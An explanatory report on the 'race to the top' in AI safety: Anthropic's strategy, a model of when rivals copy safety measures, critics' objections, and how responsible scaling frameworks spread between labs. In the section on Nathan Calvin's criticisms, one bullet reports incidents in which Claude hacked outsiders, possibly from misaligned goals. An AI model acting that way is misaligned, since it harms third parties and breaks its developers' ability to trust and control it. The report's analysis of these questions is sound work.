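# The "race to the top" in AI safety: who relies on it, how it has worked, and what it needs alongside

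## What a race to the top is, and when rivals would copy a safety measure

In AI safety, a race to the top is competition in which one company's safer practice leads its rivals to match or improve on it. A race to the bottom is competition in which each company cuts safety because its rivals do or might. Both phrases usually refer to frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done the most to popularise the idea of a race to the top. Its leaders use it to explain how a company that builds a technology they consider dangerous could make the whole industry safer.

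*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a race to the bottom as something competitive pressure can produce even if nobody intends it. A race to the top, by contrast, needs a commercially important lab to start it. A lab with weak models and few customers takes no business from its rivals, so they have little reason to care how careful it is. Anthropic also has a research reason for building frontier models. Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, told Vox in July 2023 that a shortage of chances to experiment on such models was badly holding safety research back. Billy Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, his 2024 TIME profile of the company, that some critics object that one more company at the frontier makes the competition worse.

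Anthropic was using the phrase by the summer of 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee that July, Anthropic's chief executive called the safety work in the company's latest model a contribution to a "race to the top" and hoped that others would "raise the bar even further". Kaplan took up the theme three months later at a London technology conference, as City AM reported in *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety* (2023). Anthropic had just published a set of commitments about its own systems, and he hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies. Neither man explained at any length why competitors would do so.

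Amodei gave a fuller account on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He called the race to the top Anthropic's theory of change, meaning its explanation of how its actions should bring about its goal. In this account, Anthropic sets an example that makes it more attractive or makes other companies look bad by comparison, and they copy it. He insisted that it does not matter which company wins or which one started, so long as the companies copy each other's good practices. He also tied the idea to his departure from OpenAI, where he had been a vice president of research. He said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that a company that successfully carries out its own vision will change its rivals' behaviour more than an internal critic could.

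### How one lab's practice could reach the others

Customer demand is the most obvious reason for rivals to copy a safety measure. Jack Clark, another co-founder, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". The reasoning has a long history in law and economics, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, applies it to AI. If buyers prefer safer products and can judge how safe a product is, they pay less for risky ones or avoid them, and sellers who cut corners lose revenue. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield doubted that buyers of AI can judge its safety. Consumers cannot evaluate aviation software, and large neural networks are even harder to evaluate because even specialists struggle to explain the networks' decisions. Customers would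 therefore probably reward safety they notice in daily use, such as a model not making things up, much more reliably than safeguards against misuse by strangers.

Recruits may be better judges of a lab's safety work. Amodei's main example on the Lex Fridman Podcast was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Anthropic put one of its early teams on it and had no commercial use for the results for three or four years. But the work drew researchers to the company, and Amodei would ask new hires to explain their decision to the places they had turned down. Interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. He thought some companies were inspired and others were worried about looking less responsible. Amodei has an interest in this account, and the other teams may have appeared because a young field was becoming popular, not because companies were imitating Anthropic.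 The mechanism is still plausible because researchers, as Amodei pointed out, look at substance, and a lab cannot easily fool the people it is trying to hire. He also said that employees at rival companies pushed for something similar after Anthropic published its safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies.

Public opinion and regulators form a third route. "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor," Amodei told Fridman, but looking responsible can be much easier than being responsible. Regulators can do more than embarrass a company, and Anthropic's leaders counted on them early. According to Perrigo, Amodei hoped the company's safety framework would press competitors into similar commitments and eventually inspire binding rules. Legislators can copy a practice that already works at one company, and its use there is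 evidence that compliance is possible. Amodei had asked the Senate for roughly this in 2023. Some companies had accepted safety testing voluntarily, and he suggested that legislation could make the tests mandatory for all models and require a pass before release.

The last route is proof that a measure is affordable. If a lab runs a safeguard for a year and keeps its place in the market, executives at other labs can no longer use the excuse that it would ruin them. The safeguard may also cost rivals less than it cost the first lab. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants can often free-ride on a front-runner's research, and Amodei told the Senate that many valuable safeguards would probably be simple to implement and that Anthropic was piloting a way to disclose risks to other labs. This route can work even if no customer cares about safety, but only if the measure is in fact cheap.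 If a lab adopts an expensive safeguard and loses ground in the market, its rivals have a reason not to copy it.

These routes partly conflict with the motive for going first. If safety earns money because buyers prefer the safer lab, it does so only until the other labs catch up. Amodei accepted this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that copying takes away Anthropic's competitive advantage and that the company then has to invent something new. The race therefore continues only if the leader keeps finding practices that make AI safer and also attract customers or staff, and it may run out of them.

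### The copying condition

Amodei described the AI industry's problem to Perrigo as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Amodei wanted to change the industry's environment so that the dilemma disappears. A simple inequality helps show what would have to change. The inequality and its numbers were invented for this report and do not come from Anthropic or the research literature.

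Take a lab whose rival already has some safety measure. The lab gains by copying the measure when

v × r + f > c + g

where

- v is the chance, from 0 to 1, that outsiders can tell whether the lab has the measure;
- r is the business the lab loses if they see that it lacks it;
- f is the expected legal penalty for lacking it;
- c is what the measure costs;
- g is the business the lab wins by going without the measure while its rival has it, for instance by releasing a model sooner.

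The left side adds up what the lab loses by going without the measure, and the right side adds up what it saves and wins. The routes above fit these terms fairly well. Customers account for r, as do recruits and public opinion if lost staff and reputation count as lost business. Regulators account for f. Proof that the measure is affordable lowers c, or at least executives' estimate of it.

Now set c = 1, g = 2 and r = 4, in any unit of money, and vary the rest.

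| Situation | v | f | g | Loss from going without | Gain from going without | Does the lab copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can always tell | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Outsiders can tell half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Half the time, plus a legal penalty | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Half the time, plus an agreement that cuts the gain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |

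Customers care about the measure equally in the first two rows, and it costs the same, but in the second row they are less able to see it, and the lab stops copying. With no penalty, the tipping point is v = 0.75. A penalty restores copying, as does an agreement between the labs that reduces the gain from skipping the measure. Making the measure free would not be enough to restore copying in the second row. With c = 0, adopting it would still mean giving up the head start, so the lab would get 2 either way and have no reason to adopt it.

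The hardest case is costly restraint, a safety measure that loses the company money or time and that customers do not pay for. Then r is zero, so visibility makes no difference and the condition becomes f > c + g. Even if an agreement removed g entirely, the cost c would remain, so a lab that cares only about profit would adopt the measure only if it faced some kind of penalty for not doing so.

Labs do not care only about profit. Askell and colleagues assume that they do in order to study a bad case, but they find the assumption implausible and warn that treating companies this way can make them act as if profit were all that mattered. A lab whose staff value a safeguard for its own sake has a reason to copy it that the inequality leaves out. The size of g is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues point out that being first to market sometimes brings little advantage, so there is little to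 gain from hurrying, and that close competition increases the temptation to hurry.

Rivals also usually copy a safety measure only in part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that choose how fast to push capabilities. In the model, when one lab slows to the pace they would all keep if they coordinated, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Their response depends on how the prizes are structured.

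### Two older models of racing

Theorists studied races to the bottom well before Anthropic existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

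In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of n teams then chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. If μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which means an 80% chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety.

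Safety attracts nobody in this model, which has no customers to lose and no courts. It therefore has no equivalents of r and f, and a race to the top cannot begin. The teams keep some precautions only because a disaster would ruin the winner's own project, a risk that the copying condition leaves out.

The paper's best-known finding is that teams that know their own capabilities, or everyone's, generally take more risk than teams that know nothing. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the formulas give a two-thirds chance of disaster with this knowledge and one half without it. The finding concerns knowledge of capability, whereas v concerns safety measures, so it doesn't contradict the part v plays above, though it may seem to. A lab is tempted to hurry when it knows a rival is close behind, while customers can leave a lab when they know it has no safeguards. In practice a single document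 may reveal both kinds of information, since a lab that publishes its tests for dangerous capabilities also shows how capable its model is. One exception to the model's results is that adding teams lowers the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal.

The 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues is closer to the copying condition, and in fact contains it as a special case. Two companies each choose to cooperate, by developing responsibly, or to defect. Write A for a company's payoff when both cooperate, B when it cooperates alone, C when it defects against a cooperator and D when both defect, and let p be the chance it gives to the other's cooperation. (Capitals keep these payoffs apart from the terms above.) Cooperating is rational when

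p × A + (1 − p) × B > p × C + (1 − p) × D

If the rival already has the measure, p is 1 and the only remaining condition is A > C. If N is the lab's ordinary profit, A is N − c and C is N + g − v × r − f, so A > C rearranges into the copying condition.

The more general version again accounts for the lab that has to go first. Before any rival has copied a safeguard, p is below 1, so B, the outcome for a company that adopts the safeguard alone, matters. The paper lists five factors that favour cooperation, and three of them concern this stage: trust that others will cooperate, a small loss from cooperating alone, and a large shared loss if everyone defects. A race to the top needs a company that can withstand the outcome of acting alone, or is willing to bear it.

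Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which also value speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make firms in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Regulation seems to help even voluntary schemes. The American nuclear industry's self-policing body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, and Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because its agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions gives it some f, in the terms used here.

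### What copying would leave unsolved

Even if the condition holds and every lab copies the measure, the labs may all still be unsafe. The five teams in *Racing to the Precipice* behave identically, and the result is a disaster four times out of five. In 2023, City AM reported Kaplan as saying that people could get around the guardrails of Claude, ChatGPT and basically every other model, although those companies all had guardrails. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Perrigo that he did not object to companies publishing safety policies, but wanted governments to step in so that the companies were not setting their own thresholds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that are level with each other. Both pause when their capabilities are only modestly ahead of what safety work can handle, but both race when their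 capabilities are far ahead of it and the danger is greater.

The lab's sum also leaves out harm to outsiders. If the safeguard in the table's second row would spare the public a loss of 100, the lab would still compare 2 with 3 and go without it. The 100 affects the lab's choice only if a court or regulator turns part of it into f, or customers turn part of it into r. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which also endanger pedestrians. They add that liability is limited to what a company can pay, so it covers the worst disasters least well. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* weigh only their own lost profits. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted any of society's losses.

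One lab that does not copy a safety measure may be enough for a disaster. If each of five labs independently had a 90% chance of adopting a safeguard, the chance that all five had it would be only 59%. The lab most likely to hold out may be one that has fallen behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who were trailing were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A game is weak evidence of how company boards behave, though the incentive to catch up is similar. Amodei warned the Senate in 2023 that irresponsible actors could build their own models, steal them or repurpose open ones, whatever responsible developers did. A year later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that for some dangers it does not matter if three companies out of five are safe when the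 other two are not, and he gave this as a reason for a uniform legal standard. Steven Adler, in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), likewise argues for pairing the race with "lifting up the floor", which means making a minimum of safe practice compulsory for every developer.

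## Who says they rely on it, and for what

Relying on a race to the top can mean believing that competition on safety is enough by itself, that it can be a company's main strategy as long as laws and agreements do what competition can't, or only that it is one useful pressure among several. Nobody discussed below claims that competition is enough. Amodei calls the race to the top Anthropic's strategy and also asks for binding laws. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, treats it as a helpful pressure that nobody should depend on. Some campaigners expect nothing good from competition between AI companies and want to stop it.

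### Does anyone think competition is enough?

The people who come closest argue that the market rewards alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers intend. *Want to Win the AGI Race? Solve Alignment* makes this case to companies that hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that because society cares a great deal about safety, failure to align its AGI could well be what stops a company from releasing it, so a solution might be worth a lot of money. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Will Rinehart (2026) similarly argues that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools.

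A strong incentive to work on a problem is far from a guarantee that every company will solve it. One reply to *Want to Win the AGI Race?* on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI safety, grants that labs have commercial reasons to understand and control their systems. But it distinguishes the safety problems a company must solve to sell its product from others, often more speculative, that it has no commercial reason to solve. A model that would behave badly only if it were far more capable loses the company no customers today, so r in the copying condition is close to zero.

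Amodei rejects the idea that competition is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Adler wrote in 2025 that, to his knowledge, Anthropic had never claimed otherwise.

Amodei's strongest statement in favor of the race to the top may be a passage that Adler quoted on LessWrong. In it he says the "only way" for society to manage very powerful AI is for a single company, and eventually the whole industry, to confront the trade-offs between safety and competitiveness. If a company does well on safety and stays competitive, he says, it exerts a very strong "gravitational pull" on the others. This is a bold claim that the race is necessary, but it doesn't show that the race is sufficient. Amodei also limits the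 pull to what he calls win-wins, measures that improve safety without a loss of competitiveness, so it doesn't extend to restraint that would make a company less competitive.

Adler partly blames media coverage for the belief that Anthropic is betting everything on competition, and also suggests that the company has no companion phrase to "race to the top" that stresses the need for regulation. Some coverage gives the strategy a different meaning. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who wrote in The New York Times that Amodei believes human survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors do. Amodei denied in November 2026 that the race to the top means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

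His denial is fair as a statement of what the phrase means, but Anthropic also appears to be trying to build the most powerful models before its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the document the company gave investors before it sold shares to the public. On his reading, its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic can compete in this way and still hope that others copy its safety work, and it appears to be doing both.

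### What Amodei relies on it for

Amodei gives his fullest account of what the race should achieve in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Besides setting an example for rivals, Anthropic publishes safety techniques they can adopt and detailed risk analyses, which he expects to improve society's oversight of AI. The aim is to make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. This standard is demanding because a company could make its own models very safe and still fall short if its presence made everyone else hurry. Part of the plan would still work even if no rival changed anything, since legislators and journalists can use the published risk analyses.

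His main evidence is again recruitment. He now says that once a few new hires have credited a practice for their choice, the companies they turned down "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but says that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may mention whatever the company is known for, which could lead competitors to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. Such a misunderstanding can help a practice spread, but rivals might drop it once they noticed that it brought them no better applicants.

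Amodei doesn't trust the race to address some dangers. In an earlier essay, he predicted that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on autonomy risks, the dangers from AI systems acting harmfully on their own, and wrote that "the only solution is legislation". In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opens by comparing lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If policy is that slow, voluntary practices matter most in the years before laws are in place, which may be the best argument for relying on them.

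By September he had decided that investment in safety was no longer enough and that the industry needed to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) presents this plan as a way to encourage a race to the top, yet most of it depends on agreement or law. Anthropic committed on its own to the first of three steps, giving outside assessors nearly the same access as an employee. The second step is coordination between companies in democratic countries, and some of that coordination would need government support to be legal. The third is coordination between democratic and authoritarian states. Mowshowitz found the same division in what Anthropic told investors, which was that it will host the assessors on its own but anything further has to apply to the whole industry.

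The November proposals give numbers for one part of this division. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help improve later ones, according to the Greek news site InfoCom, in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic itself plans to try 14 days. The difference fits a belief that one company can manage only a short delay and that competition won't lead others to adopt a longer one, though 14 days may just be a sensible length for a trial. InfoCom also reports his view that even one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public in danger, which rules out relying on competition alone.

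Dave Karpf, who regularly criticizes technology executives' manifestos, objects to Amodei having so much say over how these roles are divided. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's own proposals would give governments a good deal of power, so the two men are closer than Karpf's title suggests and differ more over who should design the rules.

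### Nathan Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Amodei had to defend the strategy against criticism from Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies in the interest of AI safety. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked, and Calvin was dissatisfied with how the company had answered its critics. He asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things that were hard to reconcile with its public concern about moving too fast.

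Four of them were about building AI quickly. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spent heavily on computing to speed up its own research. It had also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his September call for a slower pace.

Calvin also listed two weakened promises. The third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own when it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The company then became the first to write a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", that set no binding rules for how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

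The remaining three charges concerned Anthropic's dealings with Washington, and here Amodei accepted that the company could have done better and took responsibility:

- Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration, not by misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.
- It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House and several AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord.
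- Its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block an AI system.

Amodei's broader answer was that a good part of what Calvin disliked followed from the race to the top, a strategy the company had held for many years. He wrote that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. If he is right, the chips and the computing deals are part of the safety strategy, because they keep Anthropic where other companies have to pay attention to it. But this defence could excuse almost any spending that keeps the company ahead. Amodei needed to explain how much influence Anthropic gains with each step forward, and he didn't do so in his reply.

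Amodei put more weight on his own list of things Anthropic had done over the previous year that helped safety and cost it money. Among other things, the company supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, and put up with complaints from biologists about strict safeguards against biological weapons. It also stopped selling to companies under Chinese control. He argued that these sacrifices far outweighed Calvin's nine points.

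The list is good evidence that Anthropic gives up money for safety, but much weaker evidence that rivals follow. Amodei himself wrote that competitors sometimes win business by advertising looser biology safeguards, and that as far as he knew Anthropic was still the only frontier company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms. SB 53 does bind other companies, but they have to comply with it by law, so it doesn't show them following voluntarily. A defender could reasonably answer that sacrifices have to come first, because recruits and officials have little reason to believe a company that has never given anything up for its principles, and that a year is a short time to judge whether others will copy. The effect on rivals would still have to be shown for each practice.

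A month later Amodei described the advantage of being in front more cautiously. A footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* says that, contrary to what he calls a common assumption, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, only "not quite as powerfully." The essay also admits that being ahead speeds up the field. The size of the advantage therefore matters a great deal. If a company would keep most of its influence in second place, it could give up the lead and speed up the field less while losing little. If influence falls sharply behind the leader, the chips and the computing deals are easier to defend. "Hugely more effective" suggests a much larger advantage than "not quite as powerfully" does, and Mowshowitz seized on the admission that a company can run this race from second place.

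### What outside advocates expect of competition

In April 2025, Adler made the clearest case for treating competition as one pressure among several. He accepted that it works on some problems, because customers get upset when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy and the company then hurries to fix it. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both had problems of this kind then, and he expected that once one found a fix, the other would be under pressure to find one too.

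Adler objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. The remaining challenge, which he calls the adoption problem, is to get every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. Under competition alone, a developer may not adopt a practice, may adopt a version too weak to help, or may adopt it late. Adler pointed out that Anthropic often cites its safety framework as proof that the race to the top works, although Meta took 17 months to follow with its own. Such delays matter more when models improve faster, because by the time the last company adopts a safeguard, it may be protecting people from outdated models.

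Seventeen months is not slow by the standards of legislation, so the comparison alone doesn't favour law. Adler's case for compulsory minimum standards rests more on coverage. A law can be late, but once in force it also covers developers that no customer or recruit could embarrass. Amodei now uses a similar image, a floor, for a slightly different purpose. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to be stricter, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the law.

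Mowshowitz thinks the pull on recruits is real and mostly useful, and he credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing even when that put it at some disadvantage. But he considers the company's idea of the "top" woefully inadequate. On his view, even if every lab copied Anthropic perfectly, their standards would still be dangerous, and the race for more powerful models would go on. Adler's adoption problem arises even if the leader's practices are good enough. Mowshowitz doubts that they are, and this is probably the deepest disagreement between Anthropic and its critics in the AI safety movement. Amodei thinks that careful choices can make the risks very small. Readers who agree with him will care mostly about how fast good practices spread, but the rest will see little point in spreading them.

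Others want to stop the competition instead of improving it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems, and for governments to step in if the labs would not. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared learning from those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

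The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, wants to go further than a pause and stop research towards AGI entirely, according to *Seth Herd's shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong. Herd, who stresses that he doesn't speak for MIRI, says the institute considers catastrophe almost certain and knows its plan will probably fail, but thinks every other plan is worse. He considers its estimate of the risk too high, and says almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the risk would agree. Someone who shared MIRI's estimate would have little use for a race to the top, because slightly better practices at each lab would hardly change the outcome.

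Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has taken up the call for a ban. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, but he also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

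### Which decisions depend on rivals copying

A company or an adviser may praise the race to the top without relying on it for anything. The practical test of reliance is whether each of their decisions would still make sense if rivals copied nothing.

Training frontier models is the most important of these decisions, and some invented numbers help show what it depends on. Suppose five labs each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, for a total of 10. A careful sixth lab opens and adds only 1 point of its own, but it makes the other five hurry, which adds 0.4 points to each of them. The total is now 13. If each lab that copies the newcomer's practices becomes 1 point safer, three labs have to copy them to bring the total back to 10, and a fourth has to copy them before the world is safer than if the new lab had never opened. If all five copy them, the total falls to 8.

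The answer changes if another company would have taken the sixth place anyway. Suppose a less careful company would have opened instead, added 2 points of its own and hurried the others just as much. The total would have been 14, so the careful lab reduces the danger by 1 point even if nobody copies anything. *Two Anthropics*, a blog post on Anthropic's strategy, separates the same two arguments. One is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so labs that care about safety need to be at the frontier. The other is that competition on safety leads rivals to improve theirs, and the post treats this as the claim the strategy depends on. That is correct if the field would have moved more slowly without Anthropic, but if a more reckless company would have taken its place at once, the first argument can justify the strategy on its own.

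Amodei uses both arguments. His September essay warns that if careful companies don't build AI, they may leave it to authoritarian powers. Neither this argument nor the research argument, that safety work needs access to the most capable models, requires OpenAI or Google to copy anything. But both have weaknesses. Anthropic is bigger and faster than an average replacement would probably have been, so it may also have done more to speed up the field. And a lab can study a frontier model without trying to lead the market. The case for Anthropic leading the market depends much more on other labs copying it than the case for Anthropic existing does.

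An Anthropic employee once gave a different justification, which hardly depended on what rivals did. The company would write commitments that kept it from contributing to catastrophic risk, and would build and release models only within them. A lab that kept such commitments could claim to do little harm even if no one followed its example, apart from pushing rivals to move faster. The framework no longer commits Anthropic to slow or stop on its own, so this justification is weaker than it was, and the company needs the race to the top more.

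Slowing down unilaterally depends most directly on rivals doing the same. If one lab delays a model and no other lab does, it bears all the disadvantages of the delay, its influence may shrink, and the public gets only whatever extra safety the delay added to that lab's models. Anthropic's position that most pacing must be industry-wide is consistent with this. Its support for legislation does not depend on copying, and would become more urgent if no rival ever copied a voluntary measure.

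Career advice is harder to assess because jobs at a lab differ so much. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, kept recommending that talented engineers join Anthropic as the company turned from internal research towards commercial products. A researcher who finds a way to detect deception in Claude does some good even if no other company uses the method. An engineer who makes Claude more capable helps Anthropic stay in front, which makes the world safer only if that position gives the company influence that it uses well, or if a worse company would otherwise take its place. Advice to take the engineering job therefore relies far more on the race to the top, or on the belief that a worse company would take the lead, than advice to take the research job does.

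## Anthropic's safety framework: copied by rivals from 2023, loosened in 2026

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By the end of 2025, eleven other companies had published broadly similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its central promise to stop building more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. One of its reasons was that rivals might keep building them anyway.

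### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic wrote the policy to deal with dangers that did not exist yet. Language models in 2023 did little besides chat, and nobody knew exactly which precautions a much more capable model would need. The company therefore promised to have particular safeguards in place if a model turned out to have particular capabilities. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy of it.

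The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more capable ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to fill in the details once it understood such models better. It also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, this promise covered developing models as well as releasing them. A long pause in development would be costly restraint on a large scale, because a company can't sell models it hasn't trained.

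When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it listed four things it had hoped the original would achieve:

- Safeguards would become a condition of training and launching models, which would push the company's own staff to finish them in time.
- Other companies would introduce similar policies. This was the race to the top, and Anthropic hoped the policies would eventually become industry standards or inform laws.
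- The capability thresholds would create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would add safeguards itself and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- By the time models were very capable, governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone, such as preventing misuse by hostile states.

The last of these hopes made the promise to pause riskier than it looked. Anthropic already thought it would probably be difficult or impossible to build some later safeguards on its own, and it had promised to stop if it lacked them. Unless governments acted in time, it would have to stop alone or change the promise.

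### Who published a framework, and when

| Date | Who | What they published | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | – |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (trial version) | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 8 |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit | A promise to publish frameworks by February 2025 | 8 |
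| February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework | about 17 |
| February 2025 | xAI | Draft Risk Management Framework (final version in August) | about 17 |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies in all, by METR's count | – | 27 |

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. At the Seoul summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies hosted by Britain and South Korea, the companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed the commitments later, bringing the total to twenty, so eight signatories have no framework on METR's list of twelve.

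The three earliest frameworks have the same basic structure but differ in how firmly they bind the company.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Safety levels based on dangerous misuse and on a model's ability to act autonomously | Ratings from low to critical for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy | "Critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
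| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | No release of a model still rated high after safeguards, and no further development of one still rated critical | Put the model on hold or add other protocols |
| Outside review | Outside experts comment on the company's assessments (added in October 2024) | Independent audits, at intervals the company chooses | Under consideration |

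OpenAI came close to matching Anthropic's promise to pause, so even the most demanding part of the policy spread to one major rival, at least in writing. Google DeepMind left itself an alternative to stopping. Meta's framework included a duty to stop developing a model with critical risks, but it covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and had no threshold for models that act autonomously or speed up AI research. These differences fit the expectation that rivals copy a safety measure only in part. They also affect how much credit Anthropic can claim. The company says only that its policy encouraged others to adopt "somewhat similar standards".

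### How much of the spread came from rivalry?

OpenAI is the best example of a rival following Anthropic. In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was writing its own, which it published in December. Amodei claims that employees at rival companies pushed for something similar, which would explain the speed.

But Anthropic was only one of the influences on OpenAI that autumn. METR, then called ARC Evals, had developed the general idea of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic credited METR with inspiring its approach. A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR was publicly recommending such policies to all frontier labs. The British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November, and OpenAI made its announcement the week before the summit. Anthropic's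 example, METR's advocacy and the government's request all came before that announcement, so the timing doesn't show how much each one influenced OpenAI.

Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, so the summit may explain the timing better than rivalry with Anthropic does. The evidence for rivalry is even weaker for later companies. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft all published in February 2025, the month of the deadline set at Seoul. Their publication dates would probably have been more scattered if they had acted mainly because they were losing recruits or customers to labs with frameworks.

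Anthropic may still deserve some credit for the Seoul commitments. By the time governments asked sixteen companies to promise frameworks, three labs had already published one, which made the request look reasonable and gave the other companies examples to imitate. GovAI also describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. As these laws approached, companies had another reason to prepare a framework, because they would soon need one. Anthropic therefore probably had a large effect on what the frameworks contained and a smaller one on how many companies published them.

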